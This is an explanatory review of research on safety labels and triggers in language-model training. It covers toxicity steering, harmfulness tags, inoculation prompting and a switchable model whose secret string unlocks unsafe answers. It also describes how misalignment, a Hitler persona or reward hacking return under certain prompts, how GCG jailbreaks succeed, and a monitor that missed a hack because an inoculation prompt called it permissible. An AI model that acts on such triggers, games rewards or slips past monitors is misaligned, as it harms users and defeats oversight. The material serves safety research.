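Their steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. They compared three steering strengths on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives some of the average toxicity scores, out of 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

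| Pretraining text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model with toxic data was worse on both sets of prompts. With strong steering it was much better, but it also lost more of its ability to predict text. A loss of 2.62 is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.23 to choosing among about 25. It is fairer to compare the toxic-data model at the medium setting with the clean model at the strong setting, since their losses are similar. In that comparison, the toxic data still gave a large advantage on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but none on RealToxicityPrompts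 (14.3 against 13.3).

At the weakest steering setting, the toxic-data model was less toxic than the clean model on both ToxiGen (16.3 against 36.3) and RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 24.8), with almost equal losses. The benefit therefore seems real, but it depends on the prompts and the strength of steering. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen, which may have favoured steering on that dataset. Above 10% toxic data, toxicity under steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's.

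Adding toxic data to pretraining also made direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, more effective at reducing toxicity, as well as steering. After this fine-tuning, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5 and 13.0. This protection is in the weights, so switching off a steering program doesn't remove it. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations gained much less from the toxic data, with ToxiGen scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the model with toxic data.

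A plain instruction to be respectful also worked better on the toxic-data model, lowering its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 24.8. The clean model's score barely changed, from 31.2 to 31.0. The toxic-data model might also respond more strongly to a request for abuse, which anyone can type, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

They reran the two labelling methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues, again using only the non-toxic label when generating text. The written sentence reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, where the original labels had done well. The tag with a toxicity number did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts, at 28.3. The rerun models are listed among the clean-data comparisons, which suggests that they trained on the clean corpus and so had few toxic samples to learn from. The rerun also reports average scores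 instead of toxicity probability.

#### Resistance to attack

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic data makes a model harder to attack. They used GCG, an automated method that needs access to the weights and searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic data. The researchers take the 38.5% rate as a sign that toxic pretraining can harden models against attacks.

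The effect of steering is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the two steered models could be. The rates correspond to 92 and 77 successes. If the models were equally vulnerable and the two sets of results were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 17 percentage points.

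Both models faced the same requests, however, so a paired test would be more appropriate. Its result depends on how many requests succeeded against only one of the models, which can't be calculated from the totals. The difference would be statistically significant if there were fewer than about 60 such requests, but not if there were more. Even if the difference is significant, strong steering damaged the toxic-data model's predictions more than the clean model's, so some attacks may have failed because the model wrote less coherent text.

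#### Who controls the steering

Li and colleagues point out that the strength of steering is easy to adjust. An operator can make use of this, and so can anyone who has the weights. With steering off, the model trained with 10% toxic data is the more toxic of the two, and GCG succeeds about four times in five. Someone who can only send prompts can't change the setting, as long as the service keeps steering on.

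This experiment has no harmful label, so the equivalent test would be to steer towards toxicity, but Li and colleagues steered only away from it. If toxicity has a cleaner direction in the toxic-data model, steering towards it should produce abusive text with less damage to fluency.

Other models can be steered towards toxicity. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), prompting alone produced toxic text in only 0.5% of the cases where toxic text was the target. Adjusting the model's output probabilities raised this share considerably without further training. The experiment didn't involve toxic pretraining data, so it can't show whether such data would have made the steering stronger. But it shows that control over the serving software can help a misuser much more than prompting alone.

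### A tag that the model learns to predict

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a label as a warning signal. They scored the training text for their 1.7-billion-parameter models from 0 (safest) to 5. In text they judged unsafe, they inserted a special harmfulness tag at random positions amounting to 5% of its length, and they never put the tag in safe text. The models therefore learned that the tag tends to appear in unsafe text and that unsafe text tends to follow the tag.

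Their method, Safe Beam Search, uses only the first of these. It develops several partial replies at once and repeats four steps:

1. It extends each partial reply with its most likely next tokens.
2. It calculates how likely the model is to write the tag next after each extension.
3. It discards the half with the highest probability of the tag.
4. It keeps the most likely of the remaining extensions.

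In effect, the model acts as its own safety classifier. The operator doesn't need to put a label in the prompt but has to run this search instead of ordinary sampling.

The researchers combined the tag with several changes to the training text. They had another model rewrite moderately unsafe passages to explain the risks, turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added moral lessons based on the same material. After pretraining, all the models received instruction tuning that included refusals, then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is harmless in itself but often weakens refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests from standard safety tests.

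| Pretraining text | Compliance after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same with the harmfulness tag | about 8% |

Before the mathematics fine-tuning, all of the models complied with almost no requests. The changes to the text account for most of the improvement, and the tag accounts for roughly the last 12 percentage points, apparently with help from the search. When the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, compliance was about 30%. They conclude that the tag has to be part of pretraining, which may be right and agrees with the results of Korbak and colleagues. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of when the tag was introduced, because the model that reached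 8% had also trained on the rewritten text, which had brought compliance down to 20% without any tag.

The result for the safest text is surprising because filtering had reduced toxicity in both of the earlier labelling experiments. But toxicity and compliance are different measures. A model trained on little abusive text may produce little of it unprompted and still comply with a harmful request. Compliance also doesn't guarantee useful help, since a model can try to explain a subject that was absent from its training data. The figures therefore don't show that filtering makes a model more dangerous, and experiments on filtering and tampering had more favourable results for it.

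Maini and colleagues do not report testing the harmful tag in a prompt. Their experiments use it only to avoid unsafe text. Because the model also trained on the text after the tag, putting the tag in a prompt might make an unsafe continuation more likely. The tag's random placement could weaken this effect, because it can appear many times in a passage and most of the unsafe text around it already shows that the passage is harmful. Later training on refusals might weaken the effect further.

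The researchers released the model publicly. People who download it can skip the search and sample normally, use the tag's probability to select unsafe replies instead of rejecting them, or insert the tag directly.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same design and 600 billion training tokens, but varied when the tag and the rewritten text first appeared. One model had these interventions from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

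The best time to start the interventions depended on the method used to generate text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best at all three stages. Training on safe text alone again gave the least safe model straight after pretraining under ordinary sampling.

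With Safe Beam Search, models trained with the tag from 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining also resisted GCG significantly better than those trained with it from the start or never. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to resistance. An early tag thus gave the operator the most control over ordinary harmful requests, but not over optimised attacks.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also means using more of the rewritten text, so timing and quantity vary together. They point out that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing itself matters. General ability changed little. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% with an immediate start, 36.7% and 35.6% with the two delayed starts, and 36.1% with safe text alone.

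Sam and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish safe from unsafe text. Starting early made the two easier to separate, especially with the tag, and using the tag from the outset separated them most clearly. They suggest that the search benefits because a longer association between the tag and unsafe text makes the tag's probability more reliable. The same association might also make the tag more effective at triggering unsafe text, but they used it only to steer away from such text and do not report any outputs from prompts containing the tag.

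## Experiments that asked the finished model for the harmful behaviour

In fine-tuning studies, unlike the pretraining studies, researchers directly ask the trained model for the harmful behaviour. In the basic design, they fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same flawed examples, but add a label, such as an inoculation prompt, for only one copy. They then give each copy an ordinary prompt and a prompt that requests the flaw.

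If *H* is the rate at which a model shows the flaw, two differences matter:

protection = H(unlabelled, ordinary prompt) − H(labelled, ordinary prompt)

added compliance = H(labelled, request) − H(unlabelled, request)

Suppose the unlabelled copy shows the flaw in 50% of replies to ordinary prompts and 80% of replies to requests for it, while the labelled copy shows it in 5% and 90%. The label then reduces the flaw by 45 percentage points on ordinary prompts and increases it by 10 points on requests.

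The unlabelled copy has learned to show the flaw by default, so it is not a harmless baseline. Even if added compliance is zero, the labelled copy may behave much worse on request than the starting model.

### Inoculation with four kinds of flawed data

Wichers and colleagues used this design on four kinds of training data, usually averaging over at least five training runs.

The programs in the coding examples hard-coded the answer to the visible test, a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task. With ordinary prompts, inoculation worked well on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model. Even when every training example was a hack, models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts wrote more correct programs than the model did before training. When the researchers asked for hacks, the inoculated copies of Qwen 2 and Mixtral Instruct complied about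 as often as copies trained without inoculation. An inoculated copy of the newer Qwen 2.5 complied more often.

In the second setting, Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience were all rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 2 or less. The inoculation prompt stated this pattern as a rule. The test reviews reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on it would make many errors. With an ordinary prompt, the inoculated copy was much more accurate than the ordinary copy. With the rule in the prompt, it was less accurate than that copy, so training had made it more likely to apply a false rule when prompted. Although the attribute is harmless, this is a clear case of inoculation improving default behaviour but also increasing compliance.

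The third setting tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Gemma 2B Instruct was trained on arithmetic conversations in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the assistant praised it. Adding prompts during training that asserted the user was correct mostly reduced sycophancy when users later made mistakes, but changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made it much less effective. When the finished models were told to behave as if the user were right, the copies trained with and without the prompts showed no significant difference in sycophancy.

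For the toxic Reddit replies, the researchers trained Qwen 2 on about 24,000 posts and responses. A moderation classifier gave the responses an average harassment score of 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the five inoculation prompts lowered the model's default harassment score below that of a model that was trained normally and given a safety instruction at test time. When asked for a mean reply, the inoculated model was also less abusive than the normally trained one.

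That last result fits the account that inoculation reduces what the model has to learn. The inoculated copy learns to respond to the hostile instruction by matching the training examples, which are only moderately abusive on average. The ordinary copy learns to be that abusive without any instruction, so a request for meanness can make it even more abusive.

The table compares each inoculated copy with its ordinarily trained counterpart. The last column gives results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests used to test whether a model refuses or helps.

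| Model and training data | When asked for the flaw | On StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, hard-coded programs | No significant difference | Slightly less compliant |
| Mixtral Instruct, hard-coded programs | No significant difference | Slightly less compliant |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hard-coded programs | More compliant | More compliant |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, restaurant reviews | More compliant | No test |
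| Gemma 2B Instruct, arithmetic | No significant difference | No test |
| Qwen 2 7B, hostile Reddit replies | Less abusive | No significant difference |

Inoculation therefore has no consistent effect on compliance. The Qwen 2.5 result matters most for misuse, because the added compliance extended beyond hard-coded programs to harmful requests in general. However, it comes from single training runs, and the error bars reflect only variation among test questions, so a run with a different random seed might have given a different result. The increase for Llama 3 is better supported, since that setting used at least ten runs, but it concerns only the rating of reviews.

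Wichers and colleagues also tested whether prompts that elicit the flaw more strongly before training protect better against it when used in training. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for both sycophancy and Mixtral's reward hacking. This is mildly reassuring about misuse, because a misuser gains less from the trained model if the prompt already works on the starting model.

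In preliminary experiments on reward hacking and Reddit replies, inoculation seemed to protect the model's default behaviour less well as training steps increased. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt, and suggest mixing in general instruction-following data to preserve it.

To limit misuse, they propose adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions, but they report no test of this. The remedy seems best suited to requests that a model should always decline, such as those in StrongREJECT. It suits the inoculated flaws less well, because a user may have a good reason to ask for a blunt reply or a program that handles only one case. Refusal examples could also conflict with inoculation examples in the same training run, since the former would teach the model to decline harmful instructions and the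 latter to follow requests for a flaw.

### Malice that returns on request

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and tested it mainly on GPT-4.1, a large commercial model from OpenAI. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humanity.

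The experiments used three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. For the inoculated models, a system prompt before every training example described the assistant as malicious and evil. Each model was trained three times. After training, the prompt was removed, and the models answered eight open-ended questions 100 times each. Another model rated the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 50 counted as misaligned.

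Models trained ordinarily on each of the three datasets were misaligned at a noticeable rate. The same inoculation prompt almost eliminated this misalignment in each case, and greatly reduced it in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen 2.5 32B. The effect again depended on wording, as prompts that called the assistant malicious brought misalignment close to zero, but one that only called it evil had much less effect.

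The researchers then tested the inoculated insecure-code models with different short system prompts. With no system prompt, or one describing a helpful and harmless assistant, the models remained well behaved. A brief statement that the model was evil or malicious readily brought the misalignment back. Some prompts that only described the model as a writer of code had a similar but weaker effect. *Conditional misalignment* also investigates this kind of accidental trigger. Tan and colleagues conclude that inoculated models may learn to show a trait only in certain contexts, and they contrast this with unlearning, which aims to remove the trait.

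A model's response to a plain request for evil is less informative about misuse than it looks. Some of the response is probably obedience, and the eight questions measure only the views and intentions a model expresses. A model can give a disturbing answer about humanity without being more useful to a criminal.

The StrongREJECT benchmark comes closer to measuring how useful a model's harmful answers are. On it, inoculated insecure-code models gave slightly more harmful answers than ordinarily trained ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tan and colleagues had expected inoculated models to refuse somewhat less often, since inoculation trains a model to follow a malicious instruction. They suggest inoculating before safety training, which would avoid the conflict between the two sets of examples. It would still be unclear how reliably the model would then refuse harmful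 requests made with the inoculation prompt.

Even without an inoculation prompt, the models still wrote highly insecure code on tasks like those in training, probably because the prompt had described malice in general rather than flawed code. The training had kept broad misalignment out of the models' default behaviour but not the insecure code, which could affect users who never asked for it.

Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against a deliberately planted trigger. They built a dataset of 6,000 insecure programs, each with a special sequence in the prompt, and 6,000 secure programs without it. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a model that was misaligned when the sequence was present. Training with an inoculation prompt that described the model as turning evil when it saw an unusual token largely stopped the sequence from causing misalignment under neutral system prompts,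 even though the inoculation prompt did not name the sequence. Prompts that mentioned evil but no trigger were much less effective. A developer who suspects that someone else has planted a trigger can therefore use inoculation to weaken it.

### A deliberate switch for unsafe answers

Si and colleagues built a model that switches between constructive, unfiltered and refusing modes. It is the most direct test of how reliable a deliberate harmful mode can be.

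The starting model wrote all three replies to each prompt together, which produced 10,977 examples of each behaviour from 11,010 English prompts. The researchers put the secret string for each behaviour in the system prompt, mixed these examples with almost 40,000 ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mixture with the standard objective of predicting the reply. A bilingual version was also trained on 16,521 Chinese examples of each behaviour and had extra labels for American and Chinese content policies.

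The table below shows how a safety classifier judged replies from the English model on five test sets, averaged over the sets.

| String in the system prompt | Constructive replies | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The strings clearly control the output. The unfiltered mode was the least consistent of the three, partly because one test set, XSTest, contains 250 harmless questions alongside 200 harmful ones. Si and colleagues say that the model appropriately stayed safe on most of the harmless questions. In this mode, half of all replies to XSTest were unsafe, as were 71% of replies to its harmful questions, which implies that about a third of replies to the harmless questions were unsafe too. An operator who used this mode for red-teaming would therefore see some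 harmful replies to harmless prompts.

#### What the harmful mode adds

For some models, the paper lists only an overall safety score from 0 to 1, without an exact breakdown. The share of unsafe replies from these models is at most one minus that score. In the next table, the ordinary and jailbreak prompts come from the safety benchmark S-Eval, and HarmBench is a separate set of harmful requests.

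| Unsafe replies | HarmBench | Ordinary risky prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | at most 40% | at most 10% | at most 31% |
| Bilingual model, no string | at most 10% | at most 1% | at most 13% |
| English model, constructive string | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| English model, unfiltered string | 87% | 65% | 70% |

For a user who can only type prompts, the trained model is safer than the original, even if the operator forgets to supply a string. A random string weakened the protection somewhat, with an upper limit of 17% on jailbreak prompts. Si and colleagues attribute the safe default to behaviour inherited from Qwen3-8B. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bilingual model without a string scored 93.97 out of 100 on the English tests, compared with 78.29 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the safety learned under the strings must have carried over.

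Learning the harmful replies did not visibly damage the safe mode either. On the English tests, the switchable model scored 97.55 in constructive mode, while a comparison model trained only on the constructive replies from the same collection scored 93.03. The comparison model reached 97.58 after a second stage of preference training. However, the switchable model had also learned from the refusals, so its advantage over the comparison model before preference training may have nothing to do with the harmful replies.

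For someone who has the unfiltered string, the model is far more dangerous than Qwen3-8B, the starting model, given the same plain request. But Qwen3-8B wrote the unfiltered training replies for 99.7% of the original prompts when given a suitable instruction. If most of those replies were as harmful as intended, someone could already get much the same material from Qwen3-8B with a similar instruction. The string makes this easier and more reliable but doesn't add knowledge that Qwen3-8B lacked.

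#### The safety alignment margin

Si and colleagues also propose a measure of how distinctly the model separates its modes, which they call the safety alignment margin. They take the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer, and group these lists of scores by whether the classifier judged the finished reply constructive, unsafe or a refusal. For each reply *i*, they calculate

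s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is a reply's average distance to the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance to replies in the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.40 and *b* is 0.46, for example, *s* is 0.13. The margin is the average of *s* over all replies. It can range from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the groups overlap.

On the jailbreak prompts, the switchable model had a margin of 0.131 across its three modes, compared with 0.033 for Qwen3-8B and −0.013 for the comparison model with preference training. The researchers present the larger margin as evidence of robustness, but the comparison favours their model because they pooled its replies under three different strings, whereas every other model had one set of replies under one condition. Without a string, the switchable model's margin fell to 0.031. The higher figure shows that different strings lead to different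 first tokens, but it is little evidence of whether a user could push the model out of constructive mode. A clean separation between modes would also make the unfiltered mode more dependable for anyone who obtained its string.

The scores under attack are better evidence of robustness. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from 89.60 on S-Eval's ordinary prompts to 69.05 on its jailbreak prompts, while the switchable model's score in constructive mode fell only from 99.65 to 95.50. These attacks targeted language models in general. The only tests aimed at the switch used random strings or left the string out. A determined search for a replacement string belongs under tests of the conditioning interface.

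#### Is it a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model has been trained to show when it receives a secret trigger. Si and colleagues deny that their unfiltered mode is a backdoor. They describe the strings that activate it as explicit instructions for use in secure, auditable settings, and the mode itself as a deliberately exposed tool for red-teaming. They also argue that their training, unlike the training with covert triggers in earlier research on deceptive models, did not cause unintended misalignment.

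The distinction holds for the operator, who knows that the mode exists and can record each use of it. But it concerns only disclosure and purpose. The training has the same structure as a backdoor, because a secret string leads to unsafe answers that the model otherwise mostly avoids. Users of the service cannot see the string, and the paper calls the switching stealthy. If the string leaked, the operator could block it in the serving software, but the behaviour would remain in the weights until someone trained it out.

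The researchers withheld the model because of its unfiltered mode and released a variant, TinyR1-S-8B, without it. The variant kept the constructive and refusing modes and added one for general assistance. Using three public safety classifiers across six benchmarks, the researchers judged 96.7% of its replies safe in constructive mode. In general mode they judged only 62.4% safe, so even without the unfiltered mode, the variant scored lower there than the starting model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 70.8%.

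### Inoculation in commercial training

Some leading commercial models are already trained with inoculation prompting. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists it among the company's measures against reward hacking and says the company used it in its highest-risk settings. A footnote gives the example of a set of mathematics problems whose prompt used the technique.

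Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview called inoculation a "backup mitigation" during training. The company first tried to find and repair tasks that rewarded cheating, then monitored the model's behaviour as it trained. Inoculation was meant to stop any remaining bad behaviour from spreading into general misalignment. The company judged its training process a moderately strong safeguard overall, but it used these measures together, so that judgement does not show how much inoculation contributed.

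The update also reports that an inoculation prompt, which stops a model from treating cheating as a sign of bad character, can unexpectedly lead a monitor to treat the cheating as authorised. Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking and detected about 90% of them. One of the misses occurred because an inoculation prompt had described the hack as permissible. A developer could presumably avoid this by hiding the inoculation prompt from the monitor.

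Neither report shows whether inoculation made these models easier to misuse, because both cover harm that a model causes on its own initiative and exclude deliberate misuse by people. The production setting also differs from the published experiments. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples, whereas Anthropic describes inoculation in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and receives rewards for them. Under an inoculation prompt, such a model could discover and practise new ways to cheat, so its misbehaviour on request could exceed what a fixed dataset would teach.

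### Model size, attributes and lost refusals

Apart from Mixtral, the models that Wichers and colleagues tested have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the switchable model has 8 billion. Tan and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss as a quirk of small models because they come from GPT-4.1, which is much larger. But they tested the return of misalignment on request in models trained on insecure code. A larger model may distinguish an inoculation prompt from an ordinary one more precisely, which should improve its default behaviour, but it may also follow a malicious request more competently.

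Fine-tuning can hide the effect of inoculation by weakening refusals in both the inoculated model and the ordinarily fine-tuned model it is compared with. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers than untouched GPT-4.1, but did not differ significantly from models with ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most refusals, inoculation would have few left to remove, and the comparison would show no added compliance even if both models had become very permissive. The Qwen models in Wichers and colleagues' experiments also had few refusals to lose, because they were base models without instruction tuning. A test would be closer to what a misuser of a commercial service encounters if it started from a well-protected chat model, restored its refusals after inoculation, and only then made the harmful request.

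The inoculation experiments also cover a narrow range of harms: hard-coded tests, misjudged reviews, flattery, rudeness, insecure code and professed malice. None of the training sets taught rare, hazardous knowledge, where a label could add much more risk.

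## Tests for prompts that set off the harmful behaviour by accident

Fine-tuned models often show the harmful behaviour under prompts other than the label trained to trigger it, including some that look harmless. When this happens, ordinary users may get harmful answers they never asked for, and someone who wants to misuse the model doesn't need the exact label. Keeping the label secret or blocking it is then not enough for an operator to manage the harmful mode.

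### Emergent and conditional misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, the first models to show this effect were trained to write insecure code but also praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. The standard test is a set of eight open-ended questions, which Tan and colleagues also used. The misalignment rate here is roughly the share of coherent answers that a judging model classifies as clearly misaligned.

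Conditional misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues, which usually resemble something in the training data. In the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to suggest programming.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment. The first mixes harmless examples with the harmful ones, the second adds a round of harmless fine-tuning afterwards, and the third, inoculation, changes the training prompts so that the behaviour seems acceptable. All three removed most or all of the misalignment on the standard questions, but some of it returned when the prompts contained cues.

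Their data-mixing experiment shows that this can happen without a deliberate label. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Under ordinary prompts, GPT-4o was misaligned in less than 0.4% of answers and GPT-4.1 in less than 2.1%. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a line of Python code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. The format of the insecure examples had served as a label. A developer who avoids labels may therefore still end up with a harmful mode, and won't know what triggers it.

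### Inoculation prompts as triggers

To test inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, under a system prompt that described a malicious assistant. Tan and colleagues had already found that such models misbehave when a prompt mentions evil or code. Dubiński and colleagues tested system prompts with no obvious connection to either. Prompts that only asked for honesty or a commitment to truth brought back some of the misalignment, and one that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. The misalignment rate reached 31% in the worst case. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code, so the training on insecure code made them triggers.

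However, the experiment did not include copies trained on the insecure code without inoculation. Those copies would probably have been misaligned under many of the same prompts. The result therefore shows that triggers remain after inoculation, but not that inoculation makes them worse.

A second experiment included this comparison. The training data contained 90 questions with answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions requested an unusual answer format. Models trained on this data behave normally until someone requests the format, and then tend to take on Hitler's identity. To inoculate against this, the researchers added a system prompt about playing unexpected characters to every training example.

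The researchers then asked the models for their names, using the special format each time. Without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler in 31% of replies. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so in at most 1%, and the researchers left out one model in which inoculation had failed. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the remaining models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. A prompt that forbade unexpected characters also brought the persona back, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt.

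Inoculation did not create all of these triggers. A request for humour in role play raised the rate at which models without inoculation claimed the identity from 31% to 69%. With the same request, some inoculated models claimed it in 90% of replies and others in none. Inoculation much more clearly made its own prompt a trigger. That prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in models trained with it and reduced it to zero in models trained without it.

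Adopting the name also did not always lead to bad behaviour. On the eight standard questions, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time by default and 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% by default for models trained without inoculation. The prompt therefore raised general misbehaviour only slightly above the level produced by ordinary training.

The wording of the inoculation prompt affected how easily other prompts triggered the behaviour. A second version asked the model to answer personal questions as a famous person from the last century might have. No model trained with it claimed to be Hitler by default, and leaving out even a small part of the prompt could stop it from triggering the claim. The full prompt still triggered it in 90% of replies, and some close paraphrases worked too. A narrow description may therefore be safer than a broad one, although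 two prompts are too few to establish a rule.

The trigger can also be a type of request. GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, with the requests worded in many different ways. It showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but presenting the same questions as classroom material raised the rate to 7.1%. GPT-4o showed little effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

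### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on another model's answers. If Wichers and colleagues' account of inoculation is right, a model should change less when the examples match what it would already write under the inoculation prompt. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues prompted models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods. They then fine-tuned each model, under the same prompt, on either its own false answers or another model's. They discarded some answers by an arbitrary rule about wording, so that a model training on its own output still had something to learn.

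The table shows misalignment on the eight questions when the training-time cue is restored. The last row comes from a similar experiment in which insecure code was requested for teaching.

| Model and task | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
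| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

Training on a model's own answers helped in three of the four cases but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. A finer comparison suggests that the results vary with how unlikely the answers are under the model being trained. The researchers collected false answers from five models and ranked them in five levels by this measure. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on the most likely answers, its misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 0.2%, and it rose to 8.7% at the fourth level. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. Two sets of answers that seem equally foreign to a researcher may differ a lot in how likely they are under the model.

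This comparison also included models trained on the same false answers without inoculation. When the researchers gave these models the inoculation prompt, the DeepSeek ones were misaligned in 18% to 25% of answers, more than any of their inoculated counterparts with the same prompt. The Hitler experiment had the opposite result, so whether inoculation helps a misuser depends on the behaviour and the training data.

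Training on reasoning traces, the working that some models write before an answer, also seemed to reduce misalignment. After training on Qwen's plain false answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 18.4% under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included Qwen's reasoning. In that reasoning, Qwen often explains that the user wants a wrong answer, which may make the falsehood seem innocent. But the rate was also low, at 6.3%, when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning before training. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other differences between the datasets, and the reasoning itself accounts for about 3 percentage points.

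Both findings matter for commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning. The model trained on its own attempts, including its reasoning, so this training may have left weaker triggers than the fine-tuning experiments did. But the evaluations left out the inoculation prompt, so they could not detect a trigger that depended on it.

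### A new token instead of a sentence

An English inoculation prompt shares words and meanings with many other prompts, which may be why its effect spreads. A newly invented token has no earlier meaning to share. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether such a token would confine harmful behaviour more tightly. They used Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA base model with 120 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages:

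1. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model read 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. These described AI systems that misbehave in a special mode, named by the new token, and behave well outside it. The model also reread an equal amount of its ordinary pretraining text.
2. The model learned to hold conversations from 200,000 examples that never mentioned the token.
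3. The model learned to give harmful financial, medical and sports advice from about 18,000 conversations. The system prompt in each one said that the model was in the special mode.

The researchers then removed the token and measured how often the model gave risky advice on new questions about the same subjects. They also measured broader misalignment, averaged over six tests covering topics such as deception, compliance with forbidden requests and an offer to help the model copy its own weights. They repeated the experiment with five versions of the advice, four of them in a distinctive style such as German or verse, to check whether the model would keep the harmless style but stop giving risky advice.

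The special midtraining reduced risky advice from 0.49 to 0.21 and broader misalignment from 0.41 to 0.17. But ordinary inoculation with an English prompt reduced risky advice more, and broader misalignment by about the same amount.

The harmful behaviour also appeared without the token. O'Brien and colleagues tried three system prompts that put the model in a mode named with an ordinary English word instead of the token, and all three made the model behave worse.

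| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no mode named | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Word closest to the token's name | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Word for an isolated test environment | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Word for an imitation of reality | 0.43 | 0.33 |

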